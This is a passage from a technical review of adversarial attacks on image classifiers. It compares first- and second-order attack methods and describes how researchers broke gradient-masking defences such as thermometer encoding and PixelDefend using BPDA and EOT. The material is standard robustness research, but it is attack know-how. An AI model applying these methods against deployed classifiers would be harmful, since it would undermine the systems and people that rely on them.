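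1. The output is of order 1. Each w_ℓ·x is a standard normal variable, so f adds up k terms of random sign and divides by √k.
2. The length of the gradient is also of order 1. The gradient is (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ′(w_ℓ·x) w_ℓ, which is again k terms of random sign, each a vector of moderate length, divided by √k.
3. The Hessian is small. It equals (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ″(w_ℓ·x) w_ℓw_ℓᵀ. Along a fixed direction u of length 1, each term contains (w_ℓ·u)², which is about 1/d, so the curvature is about 1/d too. The most curved of all directions is worse, but its curvature is still only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.
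4. Moving a distance R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d. This is negligible as long as R is much smaller than √d. Since the output and the slope are both of order 1, a step of constant length along the gradient, or against it if f is positive, flips the sign before the gradient has noticeably changed.

The third step implies that an attacker would gain almost nothing from using the Hessian here. Over a move of constant length, the gradient term changes f by an amount of order 1, while curvature contributes at most about 1/√d.

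A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so for ReLU networks Bubeck and colleagues counted the units that switch on or off between x and x+δ. A unit can switch only if the magnitude of w·δ is at least that of w·x. For an input with 3,072 dimensions and a δ of length 1, they bound this probability at about 7% per unit. Few units switch, so the gradient stays nearly the same.

The proof also limits the width k. With a smooth activation, k must grow more slowly than exponentially in d. With ReLUs, k must also exceed roughly d·log²d and stay below roughly exp(d^0.24). If the unspecified constants in these bounds are set to 1, no width satisfies both for a 3,072-value input, so the ReLU theorem describes what happens as d becomes very large. Simulations suggest the effect appears at much smaller d. For networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the output's sign for every sampled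 input once d and k were above 50, and the step size needed stayed about the same as d grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and k.

These formulas also give a rough prediction for real image sizes. For a random two-layer ReLU network, the squared output and the squared length of the gradient both average ½, so the distance to a sign change, |f|/‖∇f‖, behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which averages 0.8. An input with 3,072 values has length √3,072 ≈ 55 in this setting, so the average change needed is about 1.4% of the input's length. DeepFool needed 2.3% on a trained CIFAR-10 network. The prediction is surprisingly close given that it uses no data or training, but some of the agreement may be luck, because the trained network had ten classes and many more layers.

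Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that the narrowest layer isn't too narrow compared with the widest. Widths that are polynomial in one another meet this condition. The constant in front of 1/√d in their bound grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because very deep random networks can compute an almost constant function, and a constant function has no adversarial examples.

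Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much larger class of activation functions. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the question for convolutional networks.

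Montanari and Wu also distinguish whether adversarial examples exist from whether they are easy to find. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies close to any set that covers a fair share of the surface. Any classifier that gives each label to a fair share of the sphere must therefore have adversarial examples near almost every input. To find them, an attacker still needs a direction to move in, which the gradient provides when the network is nearly linear. For very deep random networks that still produce both labels, Montanari and Wu expect the function to be rougher and a single gradient step to be less likely to reach an adversarial example, even though many may be nearby.

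### Whether training preserves the linearity

These theorems all describe untrained networks, which nobody attacks. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, which violates the theorems' assumptions. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

Many trained networks fail after a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, and FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. They also found that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to produce examples close to those PGD finds.

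Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested their √d prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained separate convolutional networks for each size. Copying adds no information, so any change in vulnerability has to come from the network. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Training on PGD examples weakened this growth, and strong enough PGD training removed it.

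A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, used networks trained with several defences, some of which simply penalised large gradients. A network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability to PGD almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. Penalising the gradient also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on PGD examples. If curvature had mattered much, a penalty on the first derivative alone should have done worse.

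But the attack budgets in these experiments were very small. The team used 0.5% of the pixel range to compare defences and 0.08% to study image size, whereas the common budget of 8/255 is about 3.1%. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so the results are strong evidence about tiny changes but much weaker evidence about the budgets researchers usually use to compare defences.

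Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the gap widened as √d. They suggest that away from its training data, a network may return to the gradients it had at initialisation. If so, theorems about random weights would apply to trained networks on new images better than one might expect.

Montanari and Wu summarise a 2022 theorem that does cover training. It establishes that two-layer ReLU networks trained to fit their data perfectly are vulnerable if the number of training examples is at most √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images √d is about 55, but the dataset has 50,000 training images, so the theorem is far from applying to a practical classifier.

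At larger budgets, tests on trained networks suggest that the loss is not close to linear. If it were linear across the whole budget, FGSM would do as well as PGD. But in the tests by Mahmood and colleagues, PGD broke ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that had withstood FGSM on many images. Mądry and colleagues report a smaller gap for a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on PGD examples. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.1% under FGSM and to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so FGSM's single step caused about three quarters of the drop that PGD did.

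FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, but training can curve the loss enough that a single gradient step fails. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks learned to classify those examples and had no robustness to PGD. An attacker who recomputes the gradient at every step can follow the curvature, but near-linearity no longer explains why the attack should end near the worst case.

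### A hundred thousand random starts

A function of thousands of variables can have an enormous number of local maxima, and PGD may stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested how much the result depends on the starting point. They took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points within the ℓ∞ budget until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

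For each image and network, the final losses fell into a narrow range with no outliers. The loss rose similarly from every starting point and levelled off after a few steps. Adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses than ordinary networks, but their final losses were just as concentrated.

The maxima that PGD found in its 100,000 runs were distinct and typically about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this distance is about 1.4 in ℓ2, nearly three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The perturbations were almost at right angles to one another. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that training works because the loss, as a function of the weights, has many minima of similar value.

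Some of the adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they would have lowered a linear loss. The restart experiment is therefore evidence against near-linearity at these budgets. It still supports the same practical conclusion, because an attacker doesn't need the best maximum if nearly every path ends at one that is about as good.

### What Mądry and colleagues conjecture

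Mądry and colleagues conjecture from these results that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They infer that a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand all first-order attacks, and call PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

Their tests of an adversarially trained MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, mostly agree with this:

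| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD towards a target label | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

With 40 steps and one start, aiming at a target label beat ordinary PGD by half a percentage point, and the Carlini–Wagner loss did slightly worse. More steps and starts mattered more than the choice of attack.

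The effect of extra starts is hard to reconcile with the claim that all maxima are about equally good. At 100 steps, the first start lowered accuracy by 7 points, and going from one start to 20 lowered it by another 2.5. This is probably because the claim is about loss, while accuracy depends on labels, and similar losses don't guarantee the same label. If all the maxima for an image lie close to the point where the label changes, a small difference in loss decides whether the attack succeeds. The 100,000-start experiment also covered only five images, too few to establish how often this happens across a test set.

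As Mądry and colleagues worded it, the conjecture covers any attack that "only uses gradients", which includes attacks that estimate curvature from differences between gradients. For a CIFAR-10 image, 3,073 gradients are enough to estimate the entire Hessian. The L-BFGS attack by Szegedy's group therefore falls within the conjecture, even though it is second-order by the convention used here. Read literally, the conjecture predicts that estimating curvature from gradients will not help an attacker much either.

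### The analogy with cryptography

Limiting the attacker in this way has a precedent in modern cryptography, which typically guarantees that a cipher is secure only against attackers whose computing time grows no faster than polynomially with the length of the key. Mądry and colleagues propose first-order attackers as the equivalent for machine learning. They limit the optimisation method instead of computing time because researchers don't yet understand well how hard many machine-learning problems are to compute. They argue that first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning in practice, so an attack class built on them covers what people can currently do.

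The analogy with cryptography is weaker than it first appears. A polynomial-time limit covers every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has invented, whereas a white-box attacker can get around a restriction to gradients by computing second derivatives. Cryptographers also prove many of their security claims from a stated assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while the claim about PGD rests on experiments with particular networks. Some defences that passed PGD tests later failed against other gradient attacks.

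### From the best gradient attack to the best attack

The main limitation, which Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, is that their experiments don't rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. The experiments only suggest that such maxima, if they exist, are hard to find with first-order methods.

The experiment could miss a higher maximum if too few starts lead to it. If 0.003% of starts did, 100,000 starts would have had a 95% chance of finding it at least once. In high dimensions, however, even a wide region can have very little volume. A box that spans 99% of the allowed range for each of 3,072 pixel values contains only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the allowed volume, so 100,000 random points would almost certainly all miss it. PGD may still enter such a box from outside if the gradient points that way, but random sampling alone is weak evidence about what a set with this many dimensions contains.

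This matters most to a defender because, in the min-max formula for adversarial training, a small loss at the worst allowed change to the input guarantees that no attack can succeed. PGD may not find the worst change, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Even if no first-order attack could beat PGD, another kind of attack might, and only a comparison with exact worst cases can show how far PGD's loss falls below the maximum.

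Whether the Hessian could provide that better attack depends on where PGD stops. If PGD has reached a true local maximum of the loss within the allowed set, using the Hessian won't improve the attack either. At a corner of an ℓ∞ budget, where the gradient pushes every pixel against its limit, any small move back inside lowers the loss regardless of curvature. A method that relies on local derivatives of any order gets stuck at these points too. This is perhaps the best reason to expect little from second derivatives.

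A second-order attacker could still beat a first-order one in two ways. It could keep increasing the loss where PGD has stalled short of a maximum. Auto-PGD's small gain over well-tuned PGD shows that PGD does sometimes stall like this. It could also use curvature early in the attack to take a different path, towards a maximum that gradient steps rarely reach. The restart experiment doesn't show how often that would work, because all 100,000 runs used the gradient to set their direction.

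## The case for using the Hessian

Advocates of second-order attacks argue that a quadratic model, built from the gradient and the Hessian, approximates a curved loss accurately over a longer distance than a linear model does, so an attack can use it to find a better direction for a step of finite size. The quadratic model can also set the length of the step, because it may reach a peak along that direction, while a linear model keeps rising along the gradient. Where the gradient is zero, the Hessian may still give a direction.

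*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the first of these arguments, that gradients lack a detailed and global view of the loss and that second derivatives add the trend of the gradient. "Global" is too strong, because an attacker computes both derivatives at a single point. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) objects to DeepFool's linear model because it can over- or underestimate the distance to a curved boundary. In the two-input example above, DeepFool overestimated the distance to the boundary by more than 40%. But the margin there was made of flat pieces, so its Hessian was zero wherever it existed and couldn't have corrected the estimate.

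### Why Newton's step does not suit an attacker

Newton's method for optimisation approximates a function with a quadratic and steps to the point where the quadratic's slope is zero. For the loss, the quadratic is the second-order Taylor approximation given earlier. Its slope is g + Hδ, which is zero at δ = −H⁻¹g. This is an excellent step for minimising a bowl-shaped function, but an attacker wants to find the highest loss within a limited distance of the input.

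Newton's step can lower the loss when the attacker wants to raise it. Along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ, the step is −a/λ, where a is the gradient's component in that direction. The step climbs to a peak where the loss curves downwards (λ < 0), but descends to the lowest point where the loss curves upwards (λ > 0). For a given a, the step is also longest in the directions where the loss curves least.

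If the loss curves upwards in any direction, the quadratic has no peak, and its highest point within the budget lies on the edge of the allowed set. For an ℓ2 budget the answer has a known form:

δ = (μI − H)⁻¹g

Here I is the identity matrix, and μ is a non-negative number larger than every eigenvalue of H, chosen so that δ has length ε. If the quadratic has a peak inside the budget, μ is zero and Newton's step is correct. There is also a special case when the gradient has no component along the direction in which the loss curves upwards most. For a small budget, μ is much larger than the entries of H, and the step points almost exactly along the gradient. As the budget grows, the step turns towards the direction of greatest upward curvature.

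Suppose the change in loss is exactly δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₁² − ½δ₂², so the gradient is (1, 1) and the curvatures are 2 and −1. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the possible steps, each scaled to length 1, compare as follows.

| Step | Change to the input | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best step, (μI − H)⁻¹g | (0.97, 0.25) | 2.12 |
| Gradient step | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.66 |
| Newton's step, −H⁻¹g | (−0.45, 0.89) | 0.25 |
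| Newton's step with the sign reversed, H⁻¹g | (0.45, −0.89) | −0.65 |

An attacker who uses the Hessian properly gains 28% more than one who follows the gradient, and one who applies Newton's method does far worse than either. But at a budget of 0.1, the best step beats the gradient step by only about 0.5%.

There is no comparable formula for an ℓ∞ budget, the most common kind. If the loss curves upwards along every pixel axis, the maximum of the quadratic approximation lies at a corner of the allowed box, but the box for a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners, too many to check. A second-order attacker therefore has to approximate the maximum even after computing the Hessian exactly.

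### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Most second-order methods never need the whole matrix H. They need only its product with a few chosen vectors, and an attacker can compute each product exactly by running backpropagation twice:

1. Compute the input gradient g, and keep a record of the calculation so that the software can differentiate it again.
2. Multiply g by the fixed vector v to get a single number, g·v.
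3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input.

The result is Hv, because the derivative of Σ_j g_j v_j with respect to x_i is Σ_j H_ij v_j. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a study of attacks that tamper with training data, uses this method on vectors of 3,072 values. The Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method for symmetric matrices, then uses the products to find the directions of greatest curvature without storing H.

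The alternative is to subtract g(x) from g(x+hv) and divide by h. If the attacker already has g(x), this takes one more gradient. Choosing h is difficult because rounding errors swamp the difference when h is too small, and the gradient changes for reasons that the Hessian at x doesn't describe when h is too large. Qian and colleagues tested several values on MNIST and got the best results at 10⁻⁵ or below. Above 10⁻⁴ their attack weakened noticeably, and at 10⁻² most of the images it produced weren't adversarial.

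If h is much smaller than 10⁻⁵, rounding error becomes a problem. A vector of length 1 with 3,072 entries has a typical entry of about 0.018, so h = 10⁻⁵ changes a typical pixel value by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Double backpropagation avoids this problem because it does not use h.

### Trust-region attacks

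A quadratic model of a network is accurate only near the point where the attacker built it. Trust-region methods handle this by limiting each step to a radius within which the model has recently made good predictions. The attack by Yao and colleagues works like this:

1. Pick a wrong class to aim for. By default this is the class whose boundary looks nearest, found as in DeepFool.
2. Build a quadratic model of the gap between the correct class's logit and the chosen class's logit.
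3. Find the change within the current radius that lowers the modelled gap the most, apply it and clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Divide the actual change in the gap by the predicted change. If the ratio is above 0.9, enlarge the radius by a fixed factor. If it is below 0.5, shrink the radius by the same factor. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes.

The radius limits a single step and is separate from the perturbation budget ε. Like DeepFool, this is a minimum-norm attack.

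For step 3, Yao and colleagues use the Lanczos algorithm, which reduces the problem to a small set of directions obtained by repeatedly multiplying by H. They say that the problem has no closed-form solution because the quadratic can curve downwards, which makes the minimisation non-convex. In ℓ2, however, the formula with μ, with its signs changed for minimisation, gives the global optimum whichever way the quadratic curves, and the attacker needs only a one-dimensional search to find μ. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation the Hessian-vector products require.

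Yao and colleagues ran most of their tests without the Hessian. They omitted it for ReLU networks because the logits are piecewise linear, which makes the second derivative of a logit gap zero almost everywhere. They included it for networks that use Swish, a smooth activation function that multiplies a unit's input z by 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The trust-region radius rule also works with a linear approximation, since it only compares the predicted change with the actual one. This weakens the argument that attackers need the Hessian to set the step length. The first-order version of the trust-region attack adjusts its steps automatically. Auto-PGD does too, using the history of the loss.

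### A Krylov-subspace attack

Qian and colleagues base their attack on the direction H⁻¹g. Inverting a matrix with 3,072 rows for every image would be expensive, so they approximate the result by a weighted sum of products:

H⁻¹g ≈ β₀g + β₁Hg + β₂H²g + … + β_{m−1}H^{m−1}g

The set of all such sums is a Krylov subspace, and m is much smaller than the number of pixel values. The attack finds the weights with GMRES, a standard method for solving linear equations:

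1. Compute the gradient g at the current image and use it as a first guess for δ.
2. Compute g − Hδ, the error left in the equation Hδ = g.
3. Multiply this error by H to get a new direction, and remove the parts that lie along earlier directions. Repeat to build up a set of perpendicular directions.
4. Choose the combination of directions that makes the remaining error shortest. Stop adding directions once the error falls below a fraction τ of its initial length.
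5. Move the image by α/N along the resulting δ, where N is the total number of iterations, and bring the image back within the budget if necessary. Return to step 1 until N iterations are done.

Qian and colleagues recommend a τ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At these settings the attack used 65 to 117 directions for CIFAR-10 images and 746 to 1,324 for ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each new direction requires another product with H, and so at least one more gradient computation. They also write that 15 directions are enough for CIFAR-10, but this conflicts with their own measurements, in which even a τ of 0.1 led to 22.

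Setting the slope of the quadratic to zero gives the step −H⁻¹g, but Qian and colleagues omit the minus sign and add H⁻¹g to the image. *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, repeats the formula. This step moves the image away from the quadratic's stationary point. To first order, it raises the loss in directions that curve upwards and lowers it in directions that curve downwards. The attack can therefore succeed when upward curvature dominates, as it does for cross-entropy on ReLU networks, but the published derivation doesn't explain why it succeeds.

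The later paper uses GMRES because of what it calls the "non-symmetrical Hessian matrix". A Hessian is symmetric wherever the second derivatives are continuous, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter there. Errors from differencing gradients may break the symmetry slightly, but with exact Hessian-vector products an attacker could use a solver for symmetric matrices that needs less computation.

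In the 2022 paper, Qian and colleagues also claim to have proved that their attack is better than PGD. They show that the gap between the best possible loss and the loss their attack reaches is at most

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3

where M limits the size of the third derivatives. But the derivation uses only the fact that both perturbations fit within the budget. The same bound holds for PGD's perturbation, and even for leaving the image unchanged. It says nothing about which attack is stronger, so that part of the case rests entirely on experiments.

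### Learning the curvature from past gradients

Quasi-Newton methods build up an estimate of the Hessian while they run. After a step s, the gradient has changed by some vector y. If the function were quadratic, its Hessian would satisfy Hs = y, so the method looks for an estimate B with

Bs = y

One such equation can't determine a large matrix. BFGS, the best-known quasi-Newton method, therefore makes a small correction to its previous estimate so that the latest equation holds. L-BFGS, the version Szegedy's group used in 2013, stores the most recent steps and gradient changes instead of the matrix.

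In *LP-BFGS Attack*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) return to the full Hessian and keep it small by changing only a few pixel values. They calculate that the Hessian for a 256 by 256 pixel colour image would take 144 gigabytes. If an attacker changes only 100 values, the matrix has 10,000 entries and fits easily in memory.

Zhang and colleagues choose the values with Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The attack changes only the values with the highest scores. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted loss term, and keeps the pixels in range with the same tanh substitution as the Carlini–Wagner attack.

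The inverse-Hessian estimate starts as the identity matrix, so the first step follows the gradient. Each later step multiplies the gradient by the current estimate, and a line search chooses how far to move. The line search also ensures that s·y is positive, which keeps every estimated curvature positive. The attack therefore always moves in a direction that lowers its objective, unlike Newton's method, which can move in a direction that raises it.

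This safeguard discards some useful information. The attacker minimises an objective that falls as the network's loss rises, so where the loss curves upwards, its part of the objective curves downwards. The loss rises faster and faster in those directions, but a matrix with only positive curvatures can't represent this. BFGS can help an attacker scale steps across pixels with very different slopes, but it can't identify the directions where upward curvature would help most.

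### When the gradient is zero

The clearest need for second-order information comes from a method for training classifiers when most images have no label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted to make a network's predictions change as little as possible around each image. They therefore looked for the small change r that alters the predictions most, and trained the network to resist it. Their measure of the alteration is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and the perturbed predictions:

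D(r) = Σ_k p_k(x) log( p_k(x) / p_k(x+r) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at r = 0 and its gradient there must be zero. FGSM and PGD, if started from the clean image, would take the sign of a zero vector and leave the image unchanged. *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) notes that the same problem arises for any distance between distributions whose minimum is zero at r = 0.

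With the value and the gradient both zero, the first term left in the Taylor approximation is the quadratic one:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

Here H is the Hessian of the divergence with respect to r. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best r is ε times the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues find it by power iteration:

1. Pick a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at r = ξd, where ξ is a small number.
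3. Scale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if a better estimate is needed, then return εd.

Step 2 approximates a Hessian-vector product by finite differencing. This normally takes two gradients, but the gradient at r = 0 is known to be zero, so the gradient at ξd is approximately ξHd. Each multiplication by H scales the component of d along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the next, every round doubles the component along the leading eigenvector relative to the component along the second. Miyato and colleagues point out that software can compute Hd exactly, but they used differencing because exact products were awkward to program in some deep-learning software of the time.

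The direction of the perturbation mattered in a small test. The team trained classifiers on 16 points in 100 dimensions and compared several training methods, including one that used random perturbations of fixed size. Virtual adversarial training and ordinary adversarial training both had much lower test error than the rest. Running more than one round of power iteration made little difference.

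With a single round, virtual adversarial training computes one gradient at a point close to the image and steps along it. One ℓ2 gradient step on the same divergence, from a tiny random start, gives the same direction. The method therefore needs only one ordinary gradient, although second derivatives explain why it works.

Most attackers can also avoid the zero gradient by choosing a different objective. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the direction that most changes the whole set of predictions from the usual adversarial direction, which most lowers the probability of the correct class. Attackers can use cross-entropy with the correct label, or with the network's predicted label if they don't know the correct one. The gradient of cross-entropy at the clean image is usually not zero. The eigenvector also doesn't determine which way to move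 along it, because r and −r give the same value of rᵀHr, though only one of them may lead towards a wrong label.

A zero gradient also doesn't always leave curvature to exploit. In the earlier two-input example, PGD didn't move when both ReLU units were off. The margin is constant in that region, so its second derivatives are also zero, and the attacker needs to start from a point outside it.

### SORA and the boundary between first and second order

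*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026, presented at ICML) estimates curvature from gradients that training already computes. The paper studies adversarial training with one-step attacks, which takes little compute but can suddenly produce a network with almost no robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

Training with a one-step attack computes an input gradient g to build the adversarial example, then runs backpropagation on that example to update the weights. Extending the second calculation back to the pixels gives another input gradient, g′, at almost no extra cost. Teymourian and colleagues measure the change in direction with PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

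PertAlign = g·g′ / (‖g‖₂‖g′‖₂)

For a short step α along v, g′ is approximately g + αHv. The part of Hv parallel to g changes the gradient's length, and only the perpendicular part turns it. The angle is therefore about α‖(Hv)⊥‖₂/‖g‖₂, where ⊥ marks the perpendicular part. Since the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²

A value near 1 means the gradient has hardly turned. In the team's tests, PertAlign fell sharply towards zero when catastrophic overfitting occurred, and it started falling before the network's accuracy under PGD did.

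PertAlign can miss curvature along the gradient itself. If g is (1, 0) and g′ is (0.5, 0.1), PertAlign is 0.98, although the slope in the original direction has halved. To choose a step size, Teymourian and colleagues therefore use a different quantity. Let p be the sign of g, the direction of an FGSM step. The quadratic model along p is

L(x+αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

If pᵀHp is negative, this peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). The second gradient supplies the unknown curvature, because p·g′ is about ‖g‖₁ + α pᵀHp. Substituting gives

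α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

In the example above, p·g′/‖g‖₁ is 0.5, so the best step is twice the one already taken. If the ratio is 1 or more, the loss doesn't curve downwards along p and the quadratic has no maximum, so the rule is to take the largest step allowed. This handles upward curvature correctly, unlike Newton's step.

The version that SORA uses in training is rougher. It replaces the α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02, so the rule gives the quadratic's peak only if the step just taken was 0.02. It also averages the ratio over past batches of training images and applies the result to the next batch. The step is capped at 2ε, which is about 0.063 at a budget of 8/255, so SORA shortens its steps only when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. Finally, it draws a separate step size for every pixel value at random between zero and α*.

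SORA used the maximum step for nearly all of training on CIFAR-10, but kept adjusting it on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. On PathMNIST, replacing the adaptive step with a fixed one reduced the trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. These results support using curvature to keep low-compute training stable, but they don't test whether it strengthens attacks on a trained network.

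By the convention used here, SORA and L-BFGS are second-order because they use the differences between gradients to choose a step size or direction, whereas PGD follows each new gradient. Neither SORA nor L-BFGS differentiates the loss twice. But differencing gradients gives the same Hessian-vector product as double backpropagation, up to numerical error, so you can't tell much about an attack's strength from whether it differentiates twice.

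## The case that masked gradients and badly chosen losses are the real limit

Some researchers think the order of the derivative matters little. When a gradient attack misses adversarial examples, they usually fix it by computing a more useful gradient or choosing a better loss. Adding the Hessian would seldom help, because it comes from the same function at the same point as the gradient.

Most of the evidence comes from people who broke published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, considered the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack at all. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences while staying as close as they could to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss.

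A model masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Some networks learn to do this during training. In other cases the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients.

### Steps with no useful derivative

Many defences process the image before it reaches the network, for example by rounding each pixel to a coarser scale. Call the processing g and the network's loss f. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) is the gradient of f multiplied by the derivative of g. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of f(g(x)), however steep f is. The second derivative of a step function is also zero between the jumps, so the Hessian doesn't help.

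Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the image forward through the whole defence, including g, without changing anything.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of g.
3. Pass that gradient back through a differentiable function that resembles g. If g(x) is close to x, the identity will do, and the gradient passes back unchanged.
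4. Take an ordinary gradient step and repeat.

Suppose g rounds a single pixel to the nearest tenth and the margin is 0.5 − 4(g(x) − 0.5). At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.5 and its true gradient is zero. If the attacker replaces g with the identity when computing the gradient, the result is −4, so the attacker raises the pixel. This is the right direction, even though the margin stays at 0.5 until x passes 0.55, where it drops to 0.1. Past 0.65 the margin is −0.3 and the predicted label is wrong.

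BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became much weaker or stopped working, presumably because they were attacking a different model.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues broke, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30% by replacing each hard threshold with a ramp on the backward pass. The network that combined both defences was less robust than one with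 adversarial training alone, because its designers had trained it against an attack too weak to find most of its adversarial examples.

Rounding errors can mask gradients just as a staircase function does. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(y) overflows once y exceeds about 88. The gradients were unstable, and removing this step broke the defence.

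### Randomness

Other defences transform the image or the network at random each time they classify something. The gradient from one random draw is correct for that draw and may be a poor guide to the next. An attacker wants an image that fools the network on most draws, so the natural objective is the average loss over the random transformations t. Differentiation and averaging can change places, which gives an estimate from n draws:

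∇ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(t_i(x), y)

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n random draws. The random error in this estimate shrinks as 1/√n, so averaging 100 draws removes about 90% of it.

Far fewer draws are often enough. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's units to zero, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step, fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

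A second defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with zeros in a random position. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that perturbations optimised against the fixed set overfitted to it. They optimised over the whole distribution of patterns instead and reduced accuracy to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten tries.

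Randomness can also make a model look breakable for reasons unrelated to perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier that scored each class by averaging over ten random samples. It misclassified 5–10% of unmodified test images on any one try, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

### Very long computations

Some defences run an optimisation loop or a large generative model on each image to remove any adversarial change before classifying it. An attacker who differentiates through this process multiplies together one factor per stage. Over 100 stages, the gradient falls to about 0.003% of its original size if each stage shrinks it by a tenth, and grows almost 14,000-fold if each stage enlarges it by a tenth. PGD normalises the gradient, so a uniform change in size would be harmless, but in practice numerical errors can also ruin its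 direction.

A purifier that removes small changes returns an image close to its input, so the attacker can use BPDA and treat the purifier as the identity on the backward pass. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more likely ones. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, and dismissed attacks through the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 9%.

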